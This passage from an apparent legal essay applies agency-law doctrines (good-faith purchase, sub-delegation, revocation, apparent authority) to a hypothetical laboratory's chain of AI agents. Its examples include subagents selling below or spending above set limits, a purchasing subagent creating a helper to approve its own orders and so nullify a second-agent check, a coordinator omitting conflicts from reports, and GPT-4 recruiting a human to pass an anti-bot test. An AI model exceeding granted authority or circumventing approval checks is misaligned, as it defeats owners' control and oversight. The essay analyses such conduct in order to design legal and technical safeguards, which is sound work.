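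Article 12, which the Code's sponsors added in 2022 and most American states have since enacted, extends the idea to "controllable electronic records", most commonly bitcoin. A person has control if they can enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record, have the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer that control, and can show that they hold those powers. Someone who obtains control for value, in good faith and without notice of another property claim, takes the record free of that claim, so an honest buyer can keep bitcoin that a hacker stole.

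The protection covers the record but often not the things it refers to. An honest buyer of a digital token that supposedly represents a painting does not automatically gain a better claim to the painting than its owner. Certain rights to payment attached to such records, however, are treated like the records themselves. A credential that gives an AI agent access to a service would probably fall outside Article 12, because its issuer can usually cancel it and several programs can hold working copies.

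The exception for money has little to do with the owner's conduct, since Finney had only sent the note by post. It exists because trade in bank notes would have been nearly impossible if innkeepers had needed to trace each one back to its first holder, whereas the buyer of a £9,000 car can ask a few questions without holding up trade.

### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

Economists have tried to explain both reasons with one principle, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents. The loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. An owner who leaves a watch with a jeweller can choose the jeweller, while the customer sees only a watch in a shop window. The cost of tracing a bank note's history is out of proportion to the note's value. The principle explains both results fairly well.

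Dividing the loss between owner and buyer works poorly when both should take precautions. Suppose an owner could spend £60 on a lock that cuts the chance of losing goods worth £10,000 by one percentage point. The lock prevents an average loss of £100, so it is worth buying. Suppose the buyer could also spend £60 on a check that prevents another £100 of average loss. Each will spend the money only if the law makes them bear more than 60% of the loss, so no division of the loss will lead both to do so.

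This problem is central to Schwartz and Scott's *Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase*, which proposes that owners should recover goods only if they took reasonable precautions. In the example, the owner would buy the lock to keep the right to recover, so the buyer would face the loss and have a reason to check. Schwartz and Scott still expect buyers to check too little, because an owner may never find them.

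Tettenborn objects that a test of fault would turn each dispute over ownership into an expensive argument about blame. Chains of sales make this worse, because if goods pass from a dishonest dealer to one buyer and then to another, a court would have to decide whose carelessness counted and how much. Partly for this reason, the 1966 committee rejected Lord Justice Devlin's proposal to divide losses between the parties. Schwartz and Scott think simple tests, such as whether the owner took a specified precaution, could replace a full inquiry into negligence.

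Economists do not agree on the best rule either. In *247 Jurisdictions in the World Get the Good-Faith Purchase Problem Wrong*, Chang (2018) counted at least 23 versions of the law in 247 jurisdictions and concluded that market overt comes closest to encouraging sensible precautions. English legislators had abolished that rule because they thought it encouraged theft.

Crawford (2024), in *The Riddle of the Good Faith Purchaser*, gives up on finding justice between two innocent people and asks how the law can discourage theft. Where a register of goods is feasible, he would let an owner defeat an honest buyer only if the owner had registered beforehand. That gives owners a reason to register and makes stolen goods harder to sell. His approach would put the loss in a case like *Moorgate* on the finance company, which seems right, because the dealer checked the register and the company had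 not registered.

### An honest buyer and an over-reaching subagent

Suppose the laboratory tells an AI agent to sell a surplus centrifuge for no less than £3,000. The agent passes the job to a sales subagent, which accepts £1,900 from an honest buyer. This closely resembles *Folkes v King*. But the *Factors Act 1889* was written for human agents and businesses, so a buyer today would probably have to rely on the subagent's apparent authority to sell at that price.

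The buyer has a good argument for keeping the centrifuge. The laboratory chose to sell through AI agents and could have made its software reject any lower offer. The buyer could not read the instructions that passed between the agents. Protecting the buyer would not retrospectively authorise the sale, because the law can treat the buyer's title separately from the agent's authority, as section 12 of the *Factors Act 1889* already does. However, the laboratory would be worse off than the car owner in 1923, because it could not sue the subagent for the missing £1,100.

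The argument against protecting the buyer starts from how easy it would be to check the seller's authority. The buyer in *Folkes* had no practical way to learn the reserve price except by asking the owner. If the sales subagent carries a signed credential that states the £3,000 minimum, the buyer's software can read it before paying, with far less effort than tracing title takes. Trade would not stall if the law expected that check. A buyer who skipped it could also have avoided the loss more easily than almost anyone in the older cases.

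Easy checking helps only if the credential contains the limit that matters. The laboratory may have put the minimum price in a prose instruction and given the subagent a credential to sell at any price. Or it may have withdrawn the subagent's authority without updating the record that buyers consult, much as Caldwell cancelled a sale by telling people whom the next buyer had no reason to ask. In both cases, a careful buyer's checks would find nothing wrong.

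Crawford's reasoning about registers suggests a workable rule in which the laboratory bears the loss if its credential permitted the sale, and the buyer bears it if the credential plainly did not. A private person buying one centrifuge might deserve more leniency than a company whose software buys equipment all day, just as collectors deserve more than art dealers. Dividing losses this way would give the laboratory a strong incentive to make its limits visible to outsiders, but would still leave disputes about vague limits, such as an instruction to accept "a fair price".

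None of this justifies letting authority grow inside the chain. The exceptions protect people who gave something of value and would lose it if the deal failed. A payment subagent that receives permission to edit the laboratory's accounts gave nothing for it, so it loses nothing if the grant is not honoured, even if it could not have known the grant was too wide.

Payments in digital assets are harder to correct. If the payment subagent sends bitcoin to a supplier that the laboratory never approved, and the supplier honestly delivers the goods, Article 12 can defeat the laboratory's claim to the bitcoin. The laboratory has to stop such a payment before the subagent sends it.

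## When delegated authority may be passed on again

An agent doing a job for someone else normally may not pass it on. Lawyers sum this up in the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". The idea is older than Ulpian's sentence about rights. Julian, a Roman jurist of the second century, wrote that only someone who held a judge's power in their own right, and not by another's favour, could entrust it to a deputy.

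The usual justification for limiting further delegation is that the principal relies on the chosen agent's judgement as well as setting a task. An owner who engages a particular broker to sell a ship relies on that broker's honesty, contacts and sense of when to accept an offer. Another broker may be just as good, but the owner has had no chance to assess them.

The maxim concerns whether an agent may pass authority on at all, while the non-increase rule limits how much the next agent receives. Suppose the laboratory's payment subagent, which may settle one £1,200 invoice, hands the job to another program with the same limit. The non-increase rule allows this, but the maxim forbids it unless someone had given the payment subagent permission to appoint a helper. A coordinator with permission to appoint any subagent it likes would satisfy the maxim but break the non-increase rule if it gave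 one of them £12,000 to spend.

A chain therefore has to pass two tests at every link. As before, let Aₖ be the set of acts that the kth grant permits. Let dₖ be 1 if that grant also allows its holder to appoint a subagent, and 0 if it does not. A new grant is valid only if

Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁ and dₖ₋₁ = 1.

Principals rarely allow all delegation or forbid it entirely, because most would let an agent delegate some tasks to some people. Much of the law on the maxim is about working out which tasks and which people when the principal never mentioned delegation.

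### Appointing a subagent

In 1868 Edward de Bussche, a shipowner, sent the steamer *Columbine* to Asia for sale. His agents there, Gilman and Co., could accept no less than $90,000. Gilman had no office at Nagasaki, so the ship's mortgage lenders wrote that the firm could no doubt "appoint some good agent" there, and cautioned it to choose with great care. With de Bussche's approval, Gilman appointed William Alt, a merchant in Japan.

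The Court of Appeal's decision on Alt's conduct, *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), became the leading English authority on subagents. Lord Justice Thesiger read the maxim narrowly, to mean that agents need the principal's authority to pass on duties they undertook to perform personally. Courts do not presume that authority, because "confidence in the particular person employed" is at the root of agency. They may infer it from the parties' conduct, the custom of the trade or the nature of the business. An unforeseen emergency can also give an agent this authority.

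American law is similar. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The official comments describe two typical situations in which an agent may do this, according to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article on how far agency law and economics can guide the control of AI agents. In one, the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. In the other, an emergency requires action to protect the principal's interests, and the agent cannot feasibly contact the principal.

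Courts are more willing to let an agent delegate routine steps that need no judgement. In *Allam v Europa Poster Services* (1968), an agent with authority to end some advertising licences could have solicitors send the notices. But in *John McCann v Pow* (1974), estate agents with the sole right to sell a flat passed the particulars to a second firm, through which the eventual buyer heard of the flat. The Court of Appeal refused the first firm its commission because the owner had never authorised it to appoint anyone else and the work called for personal skill.

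These cases suggest different answers for the two handovers in the laboratory. Paying an invoice is routine once its amount and payee are fixed, so the purchasing subagent could probably leave it to a payment subagent without special permission. Choosing reagents takes judgement, so the coordinator would need some sign that the owner accepts a purchasing subagent. The owner's choice of product might be enough if the product openly splits large jobs among subagents and the owner knows that, but it would not show consent to an outside purchasing firm.

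Even in an emergency, an agent must ask for instructions first if it can. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes from the Channel Islands, and the railway company sold them locally because they were going bad. It had to compensate the owner because it could have asked for instructions first. The case was about an emergency sale rather than appointing a subagent, but the requirement to ask is the same. An AI agent can usually message its owner within a second, so it could seldom rely on an emergency to justify acting without instructions. The case is harder to judge when the owner can be messaged but is slow to reply at two in the morning. If the laboratory's freezer has failed and the owner is asleep, there is a fair argument for letting the coordinator appoint a subagent to find a courier with dry ice, but not for letting it renegotiate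 the freezer contract.

If an agent appoints someone without authority to do so, that person's acts do not normally bind the principal. The principal may approve them afterwards, and a third party may be able to rely on apparent authority.

### Control and responsibility

Under section 3.15, a properly appointed subagent is an agent of both the person who appointed it and the original principal, so both may give it instructions. If their instructions conflict, it must follow the original principal's. For example, if the laboratory owner tells the purchasing subagent to stop buying from supplier B, the coordinator cannot tell it to carry on.

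A subagent also owes loyalty to the original principal. In February 1869 Alt, de Bussche's subagent, signed an agreement to sell the *Columbine* to a Japanese prince for $160,000. He then bought the ship himself for the $90,000 minimum. Gilman had seemed willing to let him buy it, and sent the $90,000 to de Bussche, who did not learn until June that Alt was the buyer. The Court of Appeal held that Alt, although he had told Gilman, must account to de Bussche for his whole profit, as if de Bussche had employed him directly.

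The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Otherwise an agent could escape a promise by giving the work to somebody else. The appointing agent also chose the subagent and is in the best position to supervise it, whereas the principal may not know that the subagent exists. If the purchasing subagent orders the wrong reagent, the owner can treat the mistake as the coordinator's. Software cannot pay damages, but under this rule the owner should still examine how the coordinator chose and instructed the subagent before blaming the subagent.

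English judges regarded the direct tie between de Bussche and Alt as exceptional. Usually the principal can sue only its own agent, not the sub-agent, so it may be left without a remedy. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), Barclays asked a second bank to insure its customer's cotton goods in Beirut. The second bank failed to do so, and the goods burned. The customer's contract with Barclays excluded Barclays' liability, and the customer had no contract with the second bank, so it recovered from neither.

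An agent can avoid the gap by introducing someone whom the principal then employs directly. India's Contract Act of 1872, which codified much of the English law of the time, separates this arrangement from subagency. Under the section reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Representation of principal by sub-agent properly appointed*, a properly appointed subagent's acts bind the principal in dealings with outsiders, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent. But a person whom the agent names with the principal's authority becomes the principal's own agent for that part of the work. In the example in lawx.in's *Section 194 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, a client asks a solicitor to sell an estate by auction and employ an auctioneer, who then works for the client rather than the solicitor.

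The laboratory could set up its purchasing either way, with different results under the Indian rules.

| | Coordinator appoints a purchasing subagent | Coordinator names a purchasing agent for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | the coordinator's own grant | a separate grant from the owner |
| Who answers to the owner for a bad order | the coordinator | the purchasing agent |
| What the coordinator remains responsible for | the subagent's work | taking care over the choice |
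| Effect of dismissing the coordinator | purchasing authority ends | purchasing authority continues |

Naming an agent for the owner resembles the fresh grant that *AOS* proposes, and it gives the owner one more agent to supervise.

Adding agents to a chain creates another risk for the principal, because the law generally attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this a "quintessential example of a legal fiction" that people may overlook. If a supplier warns a laboratory's human buyer that a batch of reagent is contaminated, the laboratory may be unable to plead ignorance, even if the buyer never passed the warning on. A principal therefore has good reason to care who joins the chain, even when every member stays within its spending limit.

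### Revocation and death

A principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though doing so may break a contract and lead to a claim for damages. Under section 3.10 of the *Restatement*, the withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

Delegated authority lasts only as long as the authority of the agent who passed it on. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 210 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, ending an agent's authority also ends the authority of every subagent the agent appointed. This is subject to the Act's other rules on termination, under which the termination does not take effect for the agent until the agent learns of it.

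News of a dismissal may travel slowly down a chain. Suppose the laboratory owner dismisses a human coordinator on Monday, the purchasing subagent hears on Tuesday and the payment subagent hears on Wednesday. If the payment subagent makes a payment on Tuesday, it reasonably believes that the owner still wants it. That belief is the test of actual authority, so the subagent has done nothing wrong, and the owner bears the cost of the delay.

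Software can do better if the payment service checks the root grant before each payment. The owner would cancel the grant once, and the service would refuse the Tuesday payment whether or not anyone had told the payment subagent. A small gap would remain, because an owner may revoke authority while an agent is using it. Bucci and Lu discuss this problem in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. They recommend deciding beforehand whether acts already under way may finish.

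The principal's death ends an agent's authority because the agent acts as an extension of the principal. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the current *Restatement*, explains that an agent must follow the principal's present wishes and therefore needs a living principal who could change them. She contrasts agents with fiduciaries who take a beneficiary's place and act on their own view of that person's interests. If the laboratory is a company, the company is the principal, so the coordinator's authority survives the owner's death but generally ends when the company is dissolved.

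Judges once applied this rule even when the agent could not have known of the death. In *Smout v Ilbery* (1842), a butcher kept supplying meat to a woman whose husband had sailed for China and died, months before the news reached England. Her authority to buy on his credit had ended when he died, but the court held that she was not personally liable for the meat. Under the *Restatement*, by contrast, the agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death.

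The death of an agent in the middle of a chain has the same effect on the agents below it. By analogy, if the laboratory's coordinator crashes and does not restart, the purchasing subagent should stop buying, even if it has £3,000 left and a valid credential. Nobody is supervising it any more, and nobody will combine its orders with the rest of the spring's purchases. The owner could avoid an abrupt halt by saying in advance who takes over.

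Revocation has one large exception, for powers that exist to protect the person who holds them. If a borrower gives a lender the power to sell some equipment should the borrower fail to repay, the borrower cannot cancel that power, and it survives the borrower's death. The *Restatement* therefore does not treat it as ordinary agency. A subagent that spends the laboratory's money on the laboratory's behalf has no comparable claim to keep its authority.

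### Kolt's questions about AI subagents

Kolt observes that even AutoGPT, an early and fairly rudimentary AI agent, could create further agents. An agent may also call copies of itself. An agent that lacks a skill, or can buy it for less, has the same reason to delegate as a person. Each new subagent can malfunction or fall victim to an attack, and a user who wants to stop the resulting harm may have to stop the subagents as well as the agent that created them.

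Kolt thinks the two situations in which human agents may appoint subagents could serve as a starting point for AI agents, but raises several problems. One is that the ordinary test depends on what the agent reasonably believes about the principal's consent, and researchers disagree about whether an AI agent has beliefs and, if so, what they are. This problem seems manageable, because a court or an engineer can ask what the owner's words and settings would have led a reasonable agent to conclude, without examining the model's inner states. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who favour objective standards of this kind for deciding liability.

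It would be sensible to require separate consent before an AI agent appoints a human subagent. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described researchers using the model to recruit an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. An owner who lets a coordinator create software subagents has not thereby agreed to let strangers see the laboratory's accounts. A hired person can also keep a copy of what they saw after the job has finished.

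Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well, and whose interests should prevail if they differ. *De Bussche v Alt* gives a fairly clear answer for conflicts of interest, since Alt still owed de Bussche the profit even though he had discussed his plan with Gilman. In a chain of AI agents, a purchasing subagent that stands to gain from an order should have a way to tell the laboratory owner directly, because the coordinator might omit the fact from its summary.

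If every subagent reported everything to the owner, including routine matters, the owner would be doing the coordinator's job. Kolt notes that the human principal may have much less information about a subagent than the appointing AI agent has, which makes it hard for the owner to judge such reports. An owner could reasonably ask for direct reports only about conflicts, suspected fraud and requests to exceed a limit.

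Kolt concludes that agency law is unlikely to offer a complete solution, because it was developed with human beings in mind. The reason behind the maxim also applies more strongly to some subagents than to others. A user who chooses an AI agent has chosen a particular model's judgement, and a subagent running on the same model has much the same judgement, though it may make worse decisions because it has seen only the task message. A subagent running on another company's model is closer to the second estate agent in *McCann*, whom the owner had no say in choosing.

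### Ministers, officials and outsiders

Courts also apply the maxim to government, because legislatures often choose a particular office-holder or body to exercise a power. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to discipline dockers but left it to the port manager, who suspended several men. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no effect. The board could not validate them by approving them later, because it had no power to let the manager decide. A private owner has more freedom to approve an unauthorised act afterwards, since the owner could have authorised it beforehand.

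A public body with power to delegate a decision must usually keep control over it. Illingworth's *Medieval institutions* cites the requirement that the body supervise closely enough for people to recognise the decision as its own.

Government departments could not work if courts applied this strictly to every decision that Parliament assigns to a minister. During the Second World War, an official requisitioned a factory belonging to a food company called Carltona. The company objected that the people with the legal power to requisition had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. As FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) recounts, the judges reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each personally. An official's decision counts in law as the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament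 for it.

In legal theory, the official is the minister's *alter ego*, or other self, rather than a delegate. An official in the department can therefore act for the minister even if the statute does not mention delegation, whereas an outsider needs permission.

The Supreme Court refused to extend this idea to prison staff in *Bourgass* (2015). The Prison Rules let a governor segregate a prisoner from others for up to 72 hours. Any longer required authorisation from the Secretary of State, but senior prison officers had been giving it themselves. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) reports that Lord Reed held that segregation beyond 72 hours had been unlawful, and that the rule was there to protect prisoners. The rule would offer little protection if a governor could authorise an extension personally or get a subordinate to do it. The government's lawyers had relied on an earlier case in which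 a separate agency could act for a minister. Public Law for Everyone's *Bourgass in the Supreme Court* (2015) notes that the judges in that case had detailed evidence of how the agency related to its department, while the judges in *Bourgass* had very little such evidence about the prisons.

The same point applies if the laboratory owner requires a second agent to approve orders above £2,000. The purchasing subagent could create a helper and have it approve the orders. The check would then be worthless, even if each grant of authority were narrower than the one above it, so the approving agent has to be outside the purchasing subagent's control.

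Some decisions cannot be passed on even to a minister's close colleague. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a 1972 order on the detention of terrorist suspects in Northern Ireland. A junior minister had signed the order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. The court held that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally, because the legislation distinguished between making a detention order and signing it, and let junior ministers do only the signing. The court also gave weight to the seriousness of detention without trial. Policy Exchange, a think tank, argued that the court had misunderstood the *Carltona* principle and published a proposed amendment to reverse the ruling. Parliament passed legislation for that purpose in 2023. The dispute was partly about how clearly a statute must reserve a decision to one person. An owner writing instructions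 for an AI agent can avoid a similar dispute by listing the decisions that only that agent may make.

American courts draw a similar line between insiders and outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, to decide which parts of their networks established companies must lease to competitors. The Commission left some of those decisions to state regulators, and a federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not. The court presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but to outsiders only if Congress has clearly authorised it. It treated the states as outsiders even though they are governments themselves. The court reasoned that delegating to outsiders blurs who is accountable, and that outsiders may not share the agency's national perspective. The Commission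 could still ask the states for facts and advice, as long as it made the decisions itself.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered whether a private non-profit was only advising the Federal Communications Commission. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. The non-profit estimates each quarter how much the fund will need, and the estimate determines the rate the companies pay. A lower court had struck the system down because Congress gave the Commission broad discretion and the Commission then relied on a private body. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The majority found that the non-profit worked under the Commission's rules as an adviser, and that the Commission made the final decision.

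The lower court had been troubled, with some reason, that the estimates take effect automatically if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. The power to reject a figure is of little use if nobody reads the figure, although a reviewer who can step in at any time still influences the people preparing it. Suppose the coordinator asks an outside AI agent to recommend a supplier. If the coordinator checks the recommendation against the approved list and the prices, the outside agent has given advice. But if it forwards every recommendation to the payment subagent unread, the outside agent is choosing the suppliers, even if the owner's instructions call this advice.

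### Does forbidding delegation backfire?

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, the computer-security specialist Alan Karp argues that engineers are too quick to forbid delegation. He gives the example of someone who has permission to query and update a database and wants to run a query using a program they only half trust. The safe course is to give the program permission only to query. If the system blocks further delegation in order to limit access, the person may hand over their own credential instead, which lets the program change the database as well. The records also become misleading, because two parties are using one credential.

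People who will not or cannot share a credential can still pass on the other party's requests as if they were their own. This has much the same effect as sharing it, but adds a needless step.

Limits on the length of a chain can cause the same trouble. Karp imagines a limit of three handovers that works until a company adds a step in which someone countersigns each request. The person who set the limit could not have known how the company would organise its work. Limits on who may receive authority fail in a similar way when a company reorganises.

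Karp would replace the block with a request, such as "please do not delegate" or "only delegate according to this policy". People who don't follow it would give a reason, and the owner could use the records to improve the policy. In Karp's experience, most people want to follow such policies unless the policies stop them from doing their jobs.

This evidence comes from years of consulting, not from measurements, and it is about people. It doesn't show how often an AI agent would share a credential, which depends partly on whether the agent can read it. The argument is also weaker inside a single product. Claude Code and Codex can cap the layers of subagents because the product starts each one, and an agent at the limit can often do the remaining work itself. When agents in several companies work together, nobody controls all the software, so Karp's objection is much harder to answer.

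Bucci and Lu, whose draft Karp edits, give a similar warning about shared credentials but also describe the danger of unrestricted delegation. Software can pass authority on many times before a person has looked at the first handover, and the owner may not be able to see who holds it. They conclude that designers should concentrate on the conditions for passing authority on, with the original grant as the outer limit.

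The legal maxim is milder than the technical blocks that Karp criticises. A broker can still telephone another broker, but the second broker's acts may not bind the owner, and the first broker may lose a commission or owe damages. Courts also soften the rule by inferring consent from trade custom and by not applying it to routine steps.

Owners can relieve more of the burden by consenting in advance. DeMott explains that this is how agency normally works when agents make contracts. The principal expresses a general wish at the start, which still applies in each later negotiation and can bind the principal to a deal they have come to regret. De Bussche's lenders gave advance consent when they wrote that Gilman could appoint a good agent in Nagasaki, though they did not name one.

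The laboratory owner could do the same by class. The coordinator might be allowed to appoint subagents that compare prices, check stock or pay approved invoices, provided they run on the laboratory's own systems. It would need to ask before using an outside company's agent or hiring a person. A payment subagent could likewise delegate the checking of an invoice, giving permission to read that invoice but not to make payments. The payment subagent would then not need to share its own credential. Karp's worry is that agents will share credentials in this way.

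The classes will sometimes be wrong. Bucci and Lu note that AI agents based on language models work out their approach as they go, so nobody can list every permission beforehand. If the coordinator needs a translator for a Japanese safety sheet and the owner didn't think of translators, the coordinator should ask the owner, who can add a class if the need is likely to recur. If the coordinator has to ask ten times a day, the owner will probably start approving requests without reading them.

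Consent to a conflict of interest has to be more specific. Under section 8.06 of the *Restatement*, a principal may agree in advance to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only to a particular act or to a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Simply agreeing to have an agent is not enough. The agent must also act in good faith and disclose the facts that would matter to the principal's decision. DeMott compares the standard to that for consent to what would otherwise be a deliberate wrong, such as a blow.

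Suppose the coordinator appoints a price-comparison subagent that supplier A operates on the laboratory's own systems. The subagent belongs to a class the owner approved, and it might receive only permission to read a price list. But the owner has not agreed to let supplier A compare its own prices with supplier B's.

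## When a principal is bound by authority it never gave

A supplier dealing with the laboratory's coordinator sees the order but not the owner's instructions. If the owner's own words or conduct lead the supplier to believe that the coordinator is allowed to place the order, the owner may have to pay for it, even though the coordinator had no permission. Lawyers call this apparent or ostensible authority.

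Campbell, in *Apparent authority*, says the doctrine requires the principal to represent to the third party that the agent has authority, and the third party to rely on that representation. The principal's conduct often counts as a representation. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one director run the business as if he were managing director, although it had never appointed him to that post. He engaged a firm of architects, and the company had to pay their fees. In a recent case described in Mondaq's *High Court finds investment bank entitled to success fee*, a Polish company's head of legal amended a draft contract but left an outside agent named as the company's signatory. The judge gave particular weight to that in holding the company to the contract.

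The third party cannot ignore warning signs. In *East Asia Company v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019), the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that a director had no apparent authority to sell shares for his company, partly because the other side had not relied on anything the company represented. The judges also commented, as the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2019) noted, that a third party with reason for suspicion must make the inquiries a reasonable person would make. *Tacking fraud* (2026), an article on banks and dishonest agents, emphasises that a third party with no such reason need not investigate.

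### A £15,000 order against a £10,000 limit

Last autumn the laboratory's coordinator had a larger budget. It ordered equipment from supplier A twice, for £12,000 and then £14,000, and the owner paid both invoices. This spring the owner cuts the limit to £10,000 but does not tell supplier A. The coordinator misreads its instructions and orders reagents for £15,000.

Supplier A has a strong case for the full price. The owner paid the earlier invoices, which led the supplier to treat the coordinator as the laboratory's buyer for orders of about this size, and nothing about the new order looks unusual. If the owner cancels before delivery, supplier A can claim its lost profit, which would be £3,000 if the reagents cost £12,000 to supply.

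The owner would probably win if the order had arrived with a credential stating the £10,000 limit. Supplier B, which has never dealt with the laboratory, would also lose if its only evidence was the coordinator's own assurance that it could spend £15,000.

Let A₀ again be the set of acts that the owner permits, and let E be the set of acts that a particular supplier reasonably believes the owner has permitted, because of something the owner said or did. The coordinator has permission only for acts in A₀, but the owner must answer to that supplier for any act in

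A₀ ∪ E.

E differs between suppliers and can grow even when no one in the chain grants anything. A program would miss the problem if it checked only whether each grant fits inside the one above, but refusing any order outside A₀ would prevent it.

A court might also reach this result without agency law, by treating the order as the owner's own act, carried out through software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it said. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as authority on who is responsible for an automated agent's conduct.

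### Ratification and the agent's own promise

An owner who isn't bound by an unauthorised order may still want it. If reagent prices have risen since the coordinator placed it, £15,000 may now be a bargain. The owner can ratify the order, which means approving it afterwards, and the law then treats the coordinator as having had authority from the start. Using the reagents after learning how they were ordered will usually count as approval.

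A principal can ratify a deal only if it knows the important facts, and it must ratify the whole deal or none of it, so it cannot accept £10,000 of an order and send back the rest. The agent must also have claimed to be acting for the principal. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant bought wheat in his own name at a higher price than his principals had allowed. They approved the purchase the next day but later refused delivery. The House of Lords held that the seller could not sue them, because the merchant had never told the seller that he was buying for anyone else.

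English and American law differ on what happens if the supplier withdraws before the principal ratifies. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), the Court of Appeal let a principal ratify a contract after the other side had tried to withdraw. Under the American *Restatement*, the principal can no longer ratify once the other side has withdrawn. The American rule seems fairer, since the English one lets a principal watch the market before deciding, while the supplier cannot back out.

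Ratification covers only the act the owner approves. But an owner who keeps paying over-limit invoices without comment gives the supplier good reason to expect payment of the next one, and so creates apparent authority for the future.

If the owner is not bound and will not ratify, the supplier can sue the agent. The leading case is *Collen v Wright* (1857). Wright, a land agent, agreed to let a farm to Collen for twelve and a half years, honestly but wrongly believing that the owner had authorised this. Collen sued the owner, lost, and then recovered his losses from Wright's estate, including the cost of the failed lawsuit. The judges held that a person who contracts as an agent implicitly promises that they have the principal's authority, a promise lawyers call the warranty of authority.

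Honesty and care are no defence for an agent who acts without authority. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a claim without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. They had to pay the other side's costs themselves. The woman in *Smout v Ilbery*, who escaped liability for meat she bought on her dead husband's credit, might have been held liable seventy years later.

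The warranty protects outsiders who deal with human agents but not those who deal with software, because software such as the purchasing subagent has no assets to pay supplier B. If an outside company operates the subagent as a service, supplier B could argue that the company made the promise. If the laboratory runs it, the same argument would be that the owner made the promise, although the owner has escaped liability on the contract.

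### An agent that vouches for itself

Supplier B loses in the example because an agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it. The main English case on this is *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas SA ('The Ocean Frost')*, which the House of Lords decided in 1986.

Two Danish shipowners formed a company, Armagas, to buy a ship from Mundogas and hire it back to Mundogas for three years to help pay for the purchase. They negotiated through a broker, who stood to gain from the sale. Magelssen, a vice-president of Mundogas and its chartering manager, told the broker that Mundogas would hire the ship for only one year. The broker bribed him to sign a three-year agreement anyway. To mislead his employer, Magelssen also signed a one-year agreement. Mundogas returned the ship after a year, and Armagas sued.

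The shipowners knew that Magelssen needed specific approval from his superiors for a three-year hire. They believed he had it because their own broker told them so, and they had no contact with anyone else at Mundogas. The trial judge thought that by giving Magelssen his post, Mundogas had also given him apparent authority to tell outsiders what his superiors had approved. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Justice Goff reasoned that every agent who signs a contract implies that he has authority to sign it, so this implication alone cannot bind the principal. If Magelssen could have bound Mundogas by saying that his superiors had approved the contract, he could in effect have made it on his own.

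Lord Keith accepted that an agent known to lack general authority might appear to have specific authority for one deal, but he thought this would take "a most unusual and peculiar case".

### A manager who reported an approval

Seven years later the Court of Appeal found such a case in *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank*. First Energy installed heating systems that its customers paid for by instalments, and it wanted a bank to finance them. It negotiated with Jamison, the senior manager of the bank's Manchester office, who told it that he had no power to approve a facility of that size and that the decision belonged to head office in London.

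While those talks continued, First Energy won three new contracts. In August 1990 Jamison sent it a letter offering finance for them and enclosing agreements, which First Energy completed and returned. Head office had not approved the offer and soon decided to have nothing more to do with First Energy's projects.

The bank argued that First Energy could not rely on Jamison's letter because he had told the company that his authority was limited. The Court of Appeal held the bank to the agreements. Jamison could not approve the finance, but his position gave him apparent authority to report that head office had approved it, as his letter implied. Lord Justice Evans saw no reason why authority to communicate a decision should be as limited as authority to make it. *An agent's apparent authority* (Magrath, 1993) reports that Lord Justice Steyn thought a ruling for the bank would defeat the parties'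 reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and business customers negotiate.

Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson had suggested similar reasoning in *The Raffaella* (1985). If a company lets X speak for it, and X wrongly tells an outsider that Y may sign a contract, the outsider should be able to treat X's statement as the company's. In the laboratory, X might be the coordinator and Y the purchasing subagent. Supplier A could then rely on the coordinator's introduction, provided the owner had let the coordinator speak for it about who may sign contracts.

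### Can both decisions be right?

Leow explains in *Attribution and Agency* that the principal is not bound if the agent says "I approved the deal", but is bound if the agent says "I got approval for the deal". A dishonest agent can easily choose the wording that binds the principal. Critics have remarked on the "razor-edge thinness" of the distinction, a phrase that *Agency and partnership law* (Koh and Bull, 2012) quotes from an earlier article.

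The best attempt to reconcile the decisions is the Privy Council's *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), an appeal from Jamaica. Fraser, the chief executive of an insurance company, moved pension savings of J$14.7 million from his previous employer's scheme into the company's plan. The head of the company's employee benefits division wrote to confirm that the plan had received and invested the money. Only the plan's trustees could approve such a transfer, and they knew nothing about it. When the plan closed with a surplus, the trustees left the transferred money out when calculating Fraser's share, which reduced it from about J$6.8 million to J$870,000.

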